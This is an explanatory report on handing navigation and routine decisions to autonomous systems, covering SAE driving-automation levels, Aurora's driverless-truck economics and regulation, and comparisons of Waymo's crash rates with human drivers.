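# Delegating navigation and routine decisions to autonomous AI systems: the safety, ethical and practical hurdles

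## What is handed over, and what it is meant to save

Delegating to an autonomous AI system means giving software, or a machine it controls, the authority to carry out a task and decide how to do it along the way, without a person approving each step. A passenger in a driverless taxi does this, as do a driver whose car brakes by itself in an emergency and a government office that lets software sort applications for benefits.

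People who study organisations treat delegation as more than dividing up work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, argue that whoever hands over a task must also assign authority and responsibility for it, which brings in accountability for the outcome. A human subordinate can take on all of these along with the task, but software can't. A car can take over the braking, but it can't be sued, so a person or company still has to answer for any harm, and people often disagree about which one.

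The person delegating also gives up discretion. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI agents, which are language models that use software tools over many steps to reach a goal someone has given them. A request to fix a piece of code leaves out nearly everything about how to fix it, so the agent decides those details, as well as what to report to the user afterwards. A passenger in a driverless taxi gives up discretion in the same way, but less of it. The passenger gives an address, and the car chooses the lane, the speed and how much room to leave a cyclist.

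### Three kinds of task

The tasks people hand over differ most in how much time a person has to step in.

Navigation here means moving a vehicle through traffic from one place to another. A trip lasts minutes or hours and is mostly uneventful. A person could take over at almost any point, as long as they are still paying attention.

Routine decisions are the thousands of small judgements an office makes, such as whether a form is complete or whether a claim looks suspicious. Staff have time to check any one of them but not all of them, which is usually why the office wanted software, and a mistake can sit unnoticed in a file for months. Much then depends on whether the office can undo the action. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which does no harm while it waits for review, with sending one.

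Split-second reactions, such as emergency braking, are over before a person could approve or veto them, so all human oversight has to happen beforehand, in design and testing.

### Who is driving

Engineers have a standard vocabulary for how much of the driving a road vehicle does itself. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does which part of the driving.

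| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, ready to take over at any moment | General Motors' Super Cruise |
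| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions | May look away, but must take over on request | Mercedes' Drive Pilot |
| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions and brings itself to a safe stop if it can't go on | Rides as a passenger | Waymo's taxis |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human could | Rides as a passenger | None exists yet |

Emergency braking sits at Level 0, even though it can save a life without human input, because the standard counts only sustained driving. A system that acts for one second doesn't change who the driver is. The levels divide duties between the driver and the system, so a higher number does not mean better driving. They apply to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can run at several levels in a single trip. Under the standard, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver, but is neglecting the job.

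The big change comes between Levels 2 and 3. Level 2, which most people know as driver assistance, needs a human to watch the road constantly. From Level 3 upwards, an "automated driving system", the standard's term for the hardware and software, does the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions, with nobody watching the road.

Level 3 has turned out to be an awkward compromise, because the carmaker must pay for a car that can drive itself but the customer still can't sleep in it. The car must keep driving for at least several seconds after asking the person to take over, which is enough time for someone who is reading but not for someone who is asleep. Matta's *BYD gegen Mercedes* reports that Mercedes is dropping Drive Pilot, which reached a top speed of 95 km/h, from the new S-Class. BMW has left its own Level 3 system out of the updated 7 Series and cites weak demand, according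 to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). Analysts at Mobility Global blame high cost, narrow limits on where the system works and too little actual use, according to *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The Chinese carmaker BYD, however, is testing Level 3 at up to 120 km/h, and Matta reports that a launch is conceivable around 2028.

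Another term from the standard, the operational design domain, matters for everything above Level 2. It means the operating conditions for which engineers design a system: the roads, areas, weather and times. These can be very narrow. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

When a system cannot continue, it brings itself to a safe stop, which engineers call the minimal risk condition. In the standard's example, a Level 4 taxi with a fault turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help. Stopping in the current lane can also qualify, although how safe that is depends a great deal on which lane it is.

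Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle that has requested it. For example, if a car stops in front of an object that looks too big to drive over, a remote worker might see through its cameras that the object is an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. The car still does the driving. If the worker steered or braked in real time, that would be remote driving, which the standard does not count as automation.

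### From sensing to acting

All these systems run the same loop of sensing their surroundings, predicting what will happen next, choosing a response and acting on it.

A car approaching a pedestrian crossing at night at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second and needs roughly 14 metres to stop when braking hard on a dry road. If its sensors first detect a shape on the crossing from 40 metres away, the car has about 26 metres, or just under two seconds, to decide whether to brake.

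Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply the raw data, and software tries to label the shape. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, use a case like this one, in which poor light and a partly blocked view leave the system unsure whether it has found a pedestrian, a fixed object or something else. The system uses that label to predict movement, because a pedestrian may step forward but a litter bin won't, so a wrong or wavering label makes the forecast wrong or wavering too. The planning software then chooses whether to hold speed, slow or stop before the brakes get a command. In the example, the label comes late, which delays every later step, and the car nearly hits someone.

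Chen and colleagues want the car to behave cautiously whenever its confidence is low. That seems right, but a car that brakes for every doubtful shape gives a jerky ride and risks being hit from behind. Reducing false alarms, such as braking for a shadow, usually increases missed detections, such as driving on towards a person, and vice versa.

Office software follows the same loop more slowly. An agent reads an inbox, estimates what a sender wants, picks a reply and sends it. A benefits system reads a form, estimates the chance that the claim is false, and pays or withholds the money. As at the crossing, a mistake in reading the input carries through to the final action.

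A programmer can write the steps in the middle by hand as rules, for instance that the car must slow to a given speed if anything stands within two metres of a crossing. Anyone can read such a rule, argue with it and test it. Alternatively, engineers can train a neural network on a huge number of examples, adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the behaviour they want. The network then contains no written rule about crossings for anyone to read. Carmakers are moving towards training, according to 凤凰网, with models that go straight from what the car perceives to driving actions.

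Learned behaviour is harder to check because testers can only sample it. A network that has handled ten thousand crossings correctly will probably handle the next one, but this isn't guaranteed, especially if the next one is in snow and the training examples came mostly from clear days. Small changes can also have large effects. Chen and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which minor additions to a stop sign led an image-recognition network to misclassify it as a speed limit sign. They also cite a 2017 argument by the engineers Koopman and Wagner that existing car safety standards assume predictable, rule-like machinery and so fit neural networks badly. These problems don't make hand-written rules the better choice, because streets produce more odd situations than any programmer can anticipate and write rules for.

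### The promised savings

Waymo and other developers of driverless cars promise, above all, fewer deaths. Road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). The U.S. Department of Transportation estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads that year, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. In the first half of 2026 the rate was lower, at 1.02, with 16,750 deaths, according to *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

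According to Chen and colleagues, supporters think driverless cars could save hundreds of thousands of lives a year. The usual argument is that human error causes an estimated 94 percent of serious US crashes. That figure deserves some suspicion because it comes from a NHTSA survey whose investigators recorded the last failure before each crash. If a tired driver missed a faded crossing on an unlit road, the crash would count as driver error, with no blame assigned to the road. A machine that avoids every human mistake can also make mistakes of its own. Still, the early evidence is encouraging. In one comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, Waymo's cars crashed 68 percent less often per mile than human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

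Road safety is already improving under human drivers. According to WHO, the global road death rate fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, and driverless taxis can have contributed almost nothing to that. In the places IIHS studied, people drove about 4,400 miles for every driverless Waymo mile between 2021 and 2024. The big fleets are in the United States and China rather than where the need is greatest, while road deaths in WHO's African Region have risen by 17%.

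Carmakers have also promised to give people back their time, and Level 3 was the first attempt to sell that. So far, few customers have wanted Level 3. AI companies now make the same promise for office work, although one user whom Mittal and colleagues paraphrase found that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the job. The promise of lower costs comes mainly from freight companies such as Aurora, whose driverless trucks don't have to stop for a driver to rest. Carmakers offer faster reactions through automatic emergency braking, since a computer doesn't get drowsy or glance at a phone.

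### Three questions

Whether a particular handover is worth making comes down to three questions, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require systems to match or exceed a competent human driver and manufacturers to keep monitoring performance after launch, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They don't cover driver assistance, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The draft relied on a safety case rather than a single pass mark. The law firm note Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

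The human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. That rate includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a competent driver is a stricter standard. A car could beat the benchmark and still do something at a crossing that no careful driver would do. Deaths are also too rare for a quick comparison. Human drivers average 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive nearly 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower.

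Delegation raises questions about fairness and about who answers for harm. According to WHO, more than half of the people who die on the world's roads are walking, cycling or riding motorcycles, and they never agreed to delegate anything. Engineers who set how much room a car leaves a cyclist are also deciding how much risk the cyclist should bear for the passenger's convenience. Someone applying for a benefit is in a similar position, and may not even know that software is involved. When a machine causes harm, there may be a responsibility gap, in which no person seems fairly to blame.

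It is unclear whether delegation works in ordinary use at large scale. Level 3 cars did drive themselves, but they found few buyers. Human supervision may not scale either, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that somebody has to establish how many agents one person can reliably oversee before fatigue sets in. Failures also get harder to count as fleets grow. IIHS found that US companies must report their driverless cars' crashes but not the miles those cars drive. Waymo volunteers its mileage but the other companies do not, so outsiders cannot work out how often the other companies' cars crash.

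## Aurora's driverless trucks: the promised savings

Long-distance freight should be the easiest place for automation to save money. A truck spends most of its day on the highway, often on a route it repeats, and the driver is both a large cost and the reason the truck stops for the night. Pittsburgh-based Aurora Innovation has hauled freight for paying customers in Texas with its own automated driving system since spring 2025. Its experience shows how much of the expected saving remains once the rest of the business is taken into account.

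### From one truck to ten routes

Aurora hauled its first driverless loads between Dallas and Houston, about 240 miles apart, at the end of April 2025. In mid-May PACCAR, which made the truck, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora thought this unnecessary but agreed. Aurora calls this person a "partner-requested observer". The observer doesn't drive, so Aurora kept counting the miles as driverless.

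Aurora's driverless mileage passed 100,000 miles in early October 2025 (*Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter*, 2025), and later that month the company opened a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso. By January the total was above 250,000 miles (*Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter*, 2026). *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) gives 440,000 as of June. One long-haul driver would take about four and a half years to cover that distance, at roughly 100,000 miles a year. Aurora reports no collisions that it attributes to its system, which is good news, but the mileage is still too low to estimate the rate of fatal crashes.

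The fleet has been tiny too. Aurora had five trucks running this way in October 2025 and planned ten by year-end, according to TTNews' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*. It reached ten in December, then ran fewer while preparing a new model.

Weather kept even those trucks parked some of the time. When the El Paso route opened, Aurora had not yet validated its system for rain or heavy wind, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. It had done so for both, and for fog, by February 2026, according to Aurora's *AUR Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. The network stays in the Sun Belt, the southern strip of the United States where snow is uncommon.

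The observer left the cab in July 2026, when Aurora started running trucks from another manufacturer, International, between Dallas and Houston. Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, counts ten driverless routes in the network at that point. Aurora (2026) expects to finish the year with 200 driverless trucks, and its partner Volvo plans to begin driverless runs in early 2027. For the fourteen months before that July, Aurora had paid an observer to sit in nearly every driverless truck, so it had saved nothing on labour.

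### A 1,000-mile haul

To reduce crashes caused by fatigue, US rules let truck drivers drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window before they must take 10 consecutive hours off. Drivers must also take a half-hour break from driving after 8 hours at the wheel.

This example assumes that each truck hauls a load 1,000 miles, roughly the distance from Fort Worth to Phoenix, at an average of 60 mph. Each truck also spends one hour on fuel and an inspection, and the human driver takes a half-hour break during that hour.

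| | One human driver | Driverless truck |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 16 h 40 min | 16 h 40 min |
| Fuel and inspection | 1 h | 1 h |
| Compulsory rest | 10 h | None |
| Total | 27 h 40 min | 17 h 40 min |

The human driver covers 660 miles, sleeps, and drives the other 340 the next day. The driverless truck arrives ten hours earlier, which cuts the journey time by 36 percent. The time saved matters a good deal when the cargo is strawberries or parts that a car factory is short of.

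A driverless truck delivers a load sooner only because it skips the driver's compulsory rest, so it saves no time on hauls of under 660 miles. Aurora's first two routes are both shorter than that. Dallas to Houston takes about four hours, and Fort Worth to El Paso takes ten at 60 miles an hour, just inside the legal limit for a human driver. A rested driver would therefore deliver a load on either route about as quickly as the driverless truck. The truck can leave again straight away, which helps its owner but doesn't get the load to the customer any sooner.

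Trucking firms also have older ways to keep a truck moving. Two drivers can share a cab and take turns sleeping, or a fresh driver can take over at a depot halfway. Either method gets the load to Phoenix in close to 18 hours. Sharing a cab means paying two people, and relays take careful scheduling, so firms use these methods only for loads that justify the extra pay or planning. Aurora has to compete with both methods on cost.

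### What the calculation leaves out

The American Transportation Research Institute, the trucking industry's research group, put the average cost of running a US truck in 2024 at about $2.26 a mile. Roughly a dollar of that went to the driver's wages and benefits, and Aurora hopes to capture that money.

Aurora sells its service in two forms, and 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) gives the target price for each. In the full-service form, Aurora controls and insures the truck and charges more than $2 a mile. In the other, the customer buys and manages the trucks and pays Aurora more than $0.85 a mile for the driving system and related services. Aurora wants customers to start moving to this second form in 2027.

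On the 1,000-mile haul, a customer on the cheaper plan would pay at least $850 for software instead of about $1,000 for a driver, saving at most $150. If the truck only runs between terminals beside the highway, a local driver at each end might spend two hours moving the trailer to or from a warehouse. At $35 an hour, the two drivers would cost $140, reducing the saving to at most $10. The terminals also need land, staff and fuel pumps. If swapping the trailer takes an hour at each end, the ten-hour lead shrinks to eight hours.

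Aurora could avoid much of this by driving to the customer's gate. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes work on surface streets in Houston, where traffic is slower but much messier than on an interstate. Each warehouse that a truck can reach by itself eliminates the cost of a local driver, but Aurora has to validate another set of streets.

Aurora must cover its own costs out of the 85 cents. A remote worker who costs $40 an hour and looks after one truck at 60 mph adds 67 cents a mile, which would make the business unviable. The same worker looking after ten trucks adds under 7 cents. So the saving depends on trucks rarely needing help, and on not all needing it at once.

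The sensors, computers and backup systems also add to the cost. Aurora designed its new kit to last a million miles and expects it to cost half as much as the old one. Each $10,000 of kit adds one cent a mile if it lasts that long, and two cents if it fails halfway. Insurance costs are harder to predict because insurers have decades of claims from human truckers but almost none from driverless trucks, and a single serious truck crash can cost millions of dollars.

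The remaining saving is the extra work an owner can get out of each truck. 中财网 reports that Aurora expects its full-service business to be earning at a rate of about $80 million a year once 200 trucks are running. That is $400,000 a truck, which at $2 a mile means 200,000 miles a year, about twice what a truck with one driver covers. This is feasible, at about 550 miles a day, but it requires loads waiting at both ends at all hours and warehouses that open overnight, because even a driverless truck earns nothing while it queues for a loading dock.

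These prices are still targets. In the second quarter of 2026 Aurora took in $2 million and lost $270 million, according to 中财网. Most young technology companies lose money while they develop a product, so the loss doesn't prove that the prices are unworkable at scale, but nobody has yet shown that they work. Paxton describes an agreement by the freight company Hirschbach to buy 500 Aurora-powered trucks. 中财网 calls it a memorandum of understanding, which is a weaker commitment than an order, and says the trucks are due to arrive in 2027 and 2028.

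### The warning triangles

An old rule about roadside equipment nearly stopped Aurora's driverless trucks. When a truck stops on a US highway for any reason other than ordinary traffic, the driver must switch on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, place warning devices, usually three reflective triangles, at fixed distances from the truck. A driverless truck has nobody aboard to place the devices. Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) calls the rule a de facto ban on driverless trucking.

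Waymo, which was then also developing trucks, joined Aurora in asking the US trucking regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), for an exemption to use flashing amber beacons high on the cab instead of triangles. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) describes the two studies they offered in support. In one, sponsored by Waymo, Virginia Tech researchers had 48 people drive round a test track and come upon a stopped truck, and the participants preferred the beacons to triangles. In the other, Aurora parked a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles behaved. Similar shares of drivers reacted and gave the truck more room whether it used beacons or triangles, and they reacted at similar distances.

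The Interstate 45 study is more useful because the drivers didn't know anyone was watching them. But it covers only one stretch of road, and neither report describes the weather.

Of the 51 public comments FMCSA received, 25 were in favour, 25 were against and one was neutral. Supporters pointed out that walking along a highway at night with a triangle is dangerous. Waymo and Aurora added that beacons come on immediately, while a driver may take ten minutes to set out triangles. Opponents included transport unions and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles. They asked what happens if the truck loses power, catches fire or ends up on its side. They also worried that a bend could hide a beacon on the cab, whereas a triangle can be placed far enough back for approaching drivers to see it before the bend.

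In December 2024 FMCSA refused the companies' request for a national exemption covering every operator of driverless trucks and "any configuration of similar effectiveness". The agency found too little detail and data to support an exemption that broad. Aurora challenged the refusal in court the next month. In October 2025, under a new administration, the Department of Transportation granted a three-month waiver, and Aurora announced in *An Update on Warning Beacons* (2025) that it would drop the case.

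FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) is much stricter than the original request. It specifies where the beacons go and how bright they must be, and it requires redundant power sources, which partly addresses the objection about electrical failure. Trucks must stay mainly on interstates and may not carry hazardous materials. Operators must report any crash that happens while the beacons are on or should be.

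Aurora then applied for a five-year exemption and offered its record under the first waiver as evidence. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), 34 trucks had covered more than 500,000 miles with no beacon faults and no collisions while stopped with the beacons on. But the beacons were on for a total of nearly 10 hours. Collisions with stopped trucks are so rare that the result would probably have been the same with triangles or no warning device. Most of the 500,000 miles can't have been driverless, because Aurora's driverless total grew by only about 150,000 miles over roughly the same period.

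FMCSA granted the exemption in October 2026, as the last of the waivers was running out. OOIDA still questions whether the beacons are safe enough (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*). The exemption covers certain Level 4 trucks but not ordinary ones (Cruz, 2026, *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*). This is slightly odd, because if beacons work as well as triangles, human drivers have the most to gain from them, as they have to walk down the road to set triangles out. Aurora itself suggested that FMCSA consider including human drivers.

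### Inspections and state lines

Police and state inspectors pull trucks over to check brakes, tyres, loads and papers, and they expect to talk to a driver. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which sets inspection standards across North America, has designed an alternative for driverless trucks. A specially trained inspector checks the truck before it leaves and again at set intervals on a long trip, and the truck transmits its status to officers along the road. This moves the work to the terminal and adds another wage to the operator's costs. Aurora is also testing how well its trucks navigate weigh stations.

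State law can still require a human driver. California banned tests of autonomous vehicles above 10,000 pounds until 28 April 2026, and it issued its first permits for heavy trucks in August, to Aurora and its rival Kodiak. According to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026), a safety driver must stay behind the wheel, and the trucks must mostly keep off roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less. Aurora lists California among the states that now permit driverless trucks to operate. The state's rules do allow them, but Aurora must first complete a period of testing with a driver. A driverless truck from Texas can't use its ten-hour advantage to reach Los Angeles if it has to pick up a driver at the California border.

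### Truckers' jobs

The companies argue that they are filling driving jobs nobody wants. Paxton makes the usual argument that the hours are long, the work is hard, qualifying is expensive, and firms struggle to hire despite good wages. Some of this is plainly true, since long-haul drivers can spend weeks away from home, but it is less clear that it amounts to a shortage. The economists Burks and Monaco, in *Is the U.S. labor market for truck drivers broken?* (2019), found that the market works about as well as other blue-collar labour markets, with pay and conditions attracting or deterring workers in the ordinary way. On that view, a firm that can't keep drivers could offer them more money or more nights at home.

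Estimates of how many jobs are at risk depend on where the trucks can go. The sociologist Steve Viscelli, in *Driverless?* (2018), estimated that about 294,000 long-distance jobs were at risk, far fewer than the roughly two million heavy-truck drivers in the United States. He expected new local jobs at the terminals to replace some of them, but thought many of the new jobs would pay less. Mohan and Vaishnav, in *Impact of automation on long haul trucking operator-hours in the United States* (2022), estimated that automation could affect up to 94 percent of long-haul driving hours if the trucks could handle all weather, but only about 10 percent if they stayed in the southern states. Aurora's progress with rain and fog therefore affects how much of truckers' work it could automate.

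So far the trucks have had almost no effect on employment. If Aurora gets its 200 trucks and each does the work of two drivers, they will replace about 400 people. The unions are fighting over what happens as driverless trucking expands beyond that, and over who gets to decide. Teamsters California, which represents truck drivers, sued on 5 August 2026 to have the state's new rules repealed. Popa reports that the union accuses California's Department of Motor Vehicles of avoiding a duty to study and publish the economic impact of driverless heavy trucks, and of not properly weighing the danger to other road users. The request for a study seems reasonable even for those who support the trucks. Freight companies and their customers would share the savings, while the losses would fall on a fairly small group of people, many of whom have driven trucks all their working lives.

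### Who pays for an empty mile

Driverless trucks could help other road users by running at night, when the roads are clear. But if freight gets cheaper, firms will probably send more of it by road, and Aurora's accounts don't include the delays that the additional trucks would cause other drivers.

Taxis show the problem more clearly because they drive empty between passengers. Henao and Marshall measured this for taxis with human drivers in *The impact of ride-hailing on vehicle miles traveled* (2019). Henao drove for Uber and Lyft around Denver, gave 416 rides and recorded every mile. About 41 percent of the miles had no passenger. A driverless taxi doesn't commute home at the end of a shift, which should lower the figure, but it still has to reach each passenger and return to a depot to charge.

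Those miles add to congestion in a crowded city. Erhardt and colleagues, in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (2019), estimated that weekday traffic delay in San Francisco grew by 62 percent between 2010 and 2016, and that it would have grown by only 22 percent without ride-hailing. Those cars all had drivers, who expect to be paid for their time, and that limits how long they will circle the block. Adam Millard-Ball, in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (2019), estimated that a driverless car could circle for around 50 cents an hour, far less than the cost of parking in a city centre. He calculated that privately owned driverless cars could more than double the traffic in dense urban areas by cruising to avoid parking fees. A city could discourage this by charging for empty miles, and the charge would be easier to introduce before the fleets are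 large.

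## Waymo's crash record: comparing a machine with human drivers

Aurora's trucks have driven too few miles to show much about safety, but Waymo's taxis have driven far more. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened its taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and other cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82 percent fewer crashes involving any injury.

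Waymo produced these figures itself, so it matters how the company arrived at them and whether anyone else gets a similar answer.

### Making the comparison fair

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles. At first the order covered almost any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 percent of those Waymo has reported changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph.

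People don't call the police about bumps like that. Most states require drivers to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and many drivers don't report even those crashes. Dividing all of Waymo's reported contacts by its mileage and comparing the result with police figures for human drivers therefore makes Waymo look much worse than it is. NHTSA raised the damage threshold for company reports in June 2025, which made the two sets of data more comparable. Companies still report more fully than human drivers because they risk trouble with the regulator if they don't.

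Waymo compares only crashes that are hard to overlook, which are those in which someone reports an injury, an airbag goes off, or the police record a serious injury or death. It also adjusts for injury crashes that human drivers don't report. NHTSA estimates that the police don't hear about 32 percent of injury crashes, so every 68 in their records represent about 100 actual crashes. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate by 47 percent. This correction favors Waymo, but without it, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, although people probably fail to report some of those too.

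A comparison can also mislead if it counts crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for Waymo. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two cars crashed, so the rate is one crashed car per 100 miles. A taxi company that counts only its own cars would also record one crashed car per 100 miles if they crashed at the same rate. Comparing that with one crash per 200 miles would make the company look twice as dangerous as the human drivers. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers.

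The roads have to match as well. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo takes data on human crashes and mileage from the same places, road types and vehicle types as its own. Waymo leaves out freeways because it has driven few miles on them. It then weights the human crash rate by where its taxis go. If they drive a third of their miles downtown, the downtown crash rate gets a third of the weight in the benchmark. Waymo can't do the same for time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. This may make Waymo look worse in the comparison, since crash rates are higher late at night and taxis do a lot of late-night driving.

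The last step is to allow for luck. Waymo's 95 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had about 3. A count that small could partly reflect luck, but even the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval around three crashes is just under nine, which would still be 85 percent fewer than 58. The human rate comes from billions of miles of driving, so chance has little effect on it.

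### Results by crash type

Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, but would have been in about 1,020 if they had crashed at the same rate as human drivers. The table makes the same comparison for the main types of crash, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
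| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is much smaller for front-to-rear crashes than for most other types. These make up about a sixth of human drivers' crashes but nearly half of Waymo's. The obvious explanation is that a careful driver can avoid hitting the car in front but can't do much to avoid being hit from behind.

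Crash reports mostly support this. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) looked at driverless vehicles from all US companies and found that they rear-ended others about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

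Sudden or unnecessary braking could still be part of the problem. If driverless cars brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them, the cars will get hit more often, and each crash will be recorded as the other driver's mistake. Understanding AI found a couple of cases in which a Waymo may have stopped for something that wasn't there.

The companies also write these reports. Jang used a language model to identify from them which vehicle hit the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless vehicle did so in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these from the written accounts. This is a good reason to trust counts of injuries and airbag deployments more than judgements about blame.

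### An outside check

The insurance institute IIHS found 68 percent fewer crashes in the most thorough independent comparison so far, which it published in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 1,692 reports filed under NHTSA's order between 2021 and 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. Excluding those that took place on private property, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes left 736.

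The three researchers removed trivial crashes from the self-driving data rather than adding unreported crashes to the human data. They read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its door. At least two of the three had to agree. Only 159 crashes qualified, including the "maybes", and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver.

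Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. This is a 68 percent reduction, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent.

| | Waymo's own comparison | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes counted | Injury, airbag or serious injury | Any that a reasonable person would report |
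| Unreported human crashes | Added for injury crashes | Not added; minor Waymo crashes removed |
| Human drivers' area | Weighted towards streets Waymo uses | Whole urban area |
| Main result | 82% fewer injury crashes | 68% fewer crashes of all severities |

Most of the gap between 82 and 68 percent arises because the two figures count different crashes. The IIHS figure includes minor collisions, and when Teoh and colleagues counted only crashes with injuries, Waymo's rate was 81 percent lower than that of human drivers. Two teams using quite different methods got almost the same result for injury crashes, which is the best reason to believe Waymo's figure.

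The San Francisco result is harder to explain. IIHS counted 25 Waymo crashes there, only 35 percent fewer than the roughly 38 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 4 to 58 percent. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in the city.

The difference between the human benchmarks explains much of this. Waymo puts the rate for human drivers in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS puts it at 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure to about 1.87, leaving Waymo's benchmark 3.6 times as high. Geography probably accounts for most of the remaining gap. The IIHS area includes Oakland and other places across the region, whereas Waymo's taxis drove mainly in the dense city of San Francisco, where people crash more often per mile.

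Comparing crash rates on similar streets is right in principle, but an adjustment this large deserves outside scrutiny when it comes from the company that benefits. As a rough test, Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is still 64 percent below the lower human figure of 1.87.

IIHS found no improvement in Austin, but the sample was too small for this to mean much. Waymo's cars had two crashes there in 555,000 miles, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. One fewer crash would have made Waymo's rate 48 percent lower than the human rate instead of slightly higher. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes.

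### Insurance claims

Insurance data do not depend on what people tell the police. They also give a rough idea of fault, because people file liability claims when they think the other side should pay.

The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of such claims. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found no injury claims and 76 percent fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers. The second covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had nine property-damage claims over that distance, 88 percent fewer than human drivers, and two injury claims, 92 percent fewer. Human drivers would have had about 75 property-damage claims and about 25 injury claims.

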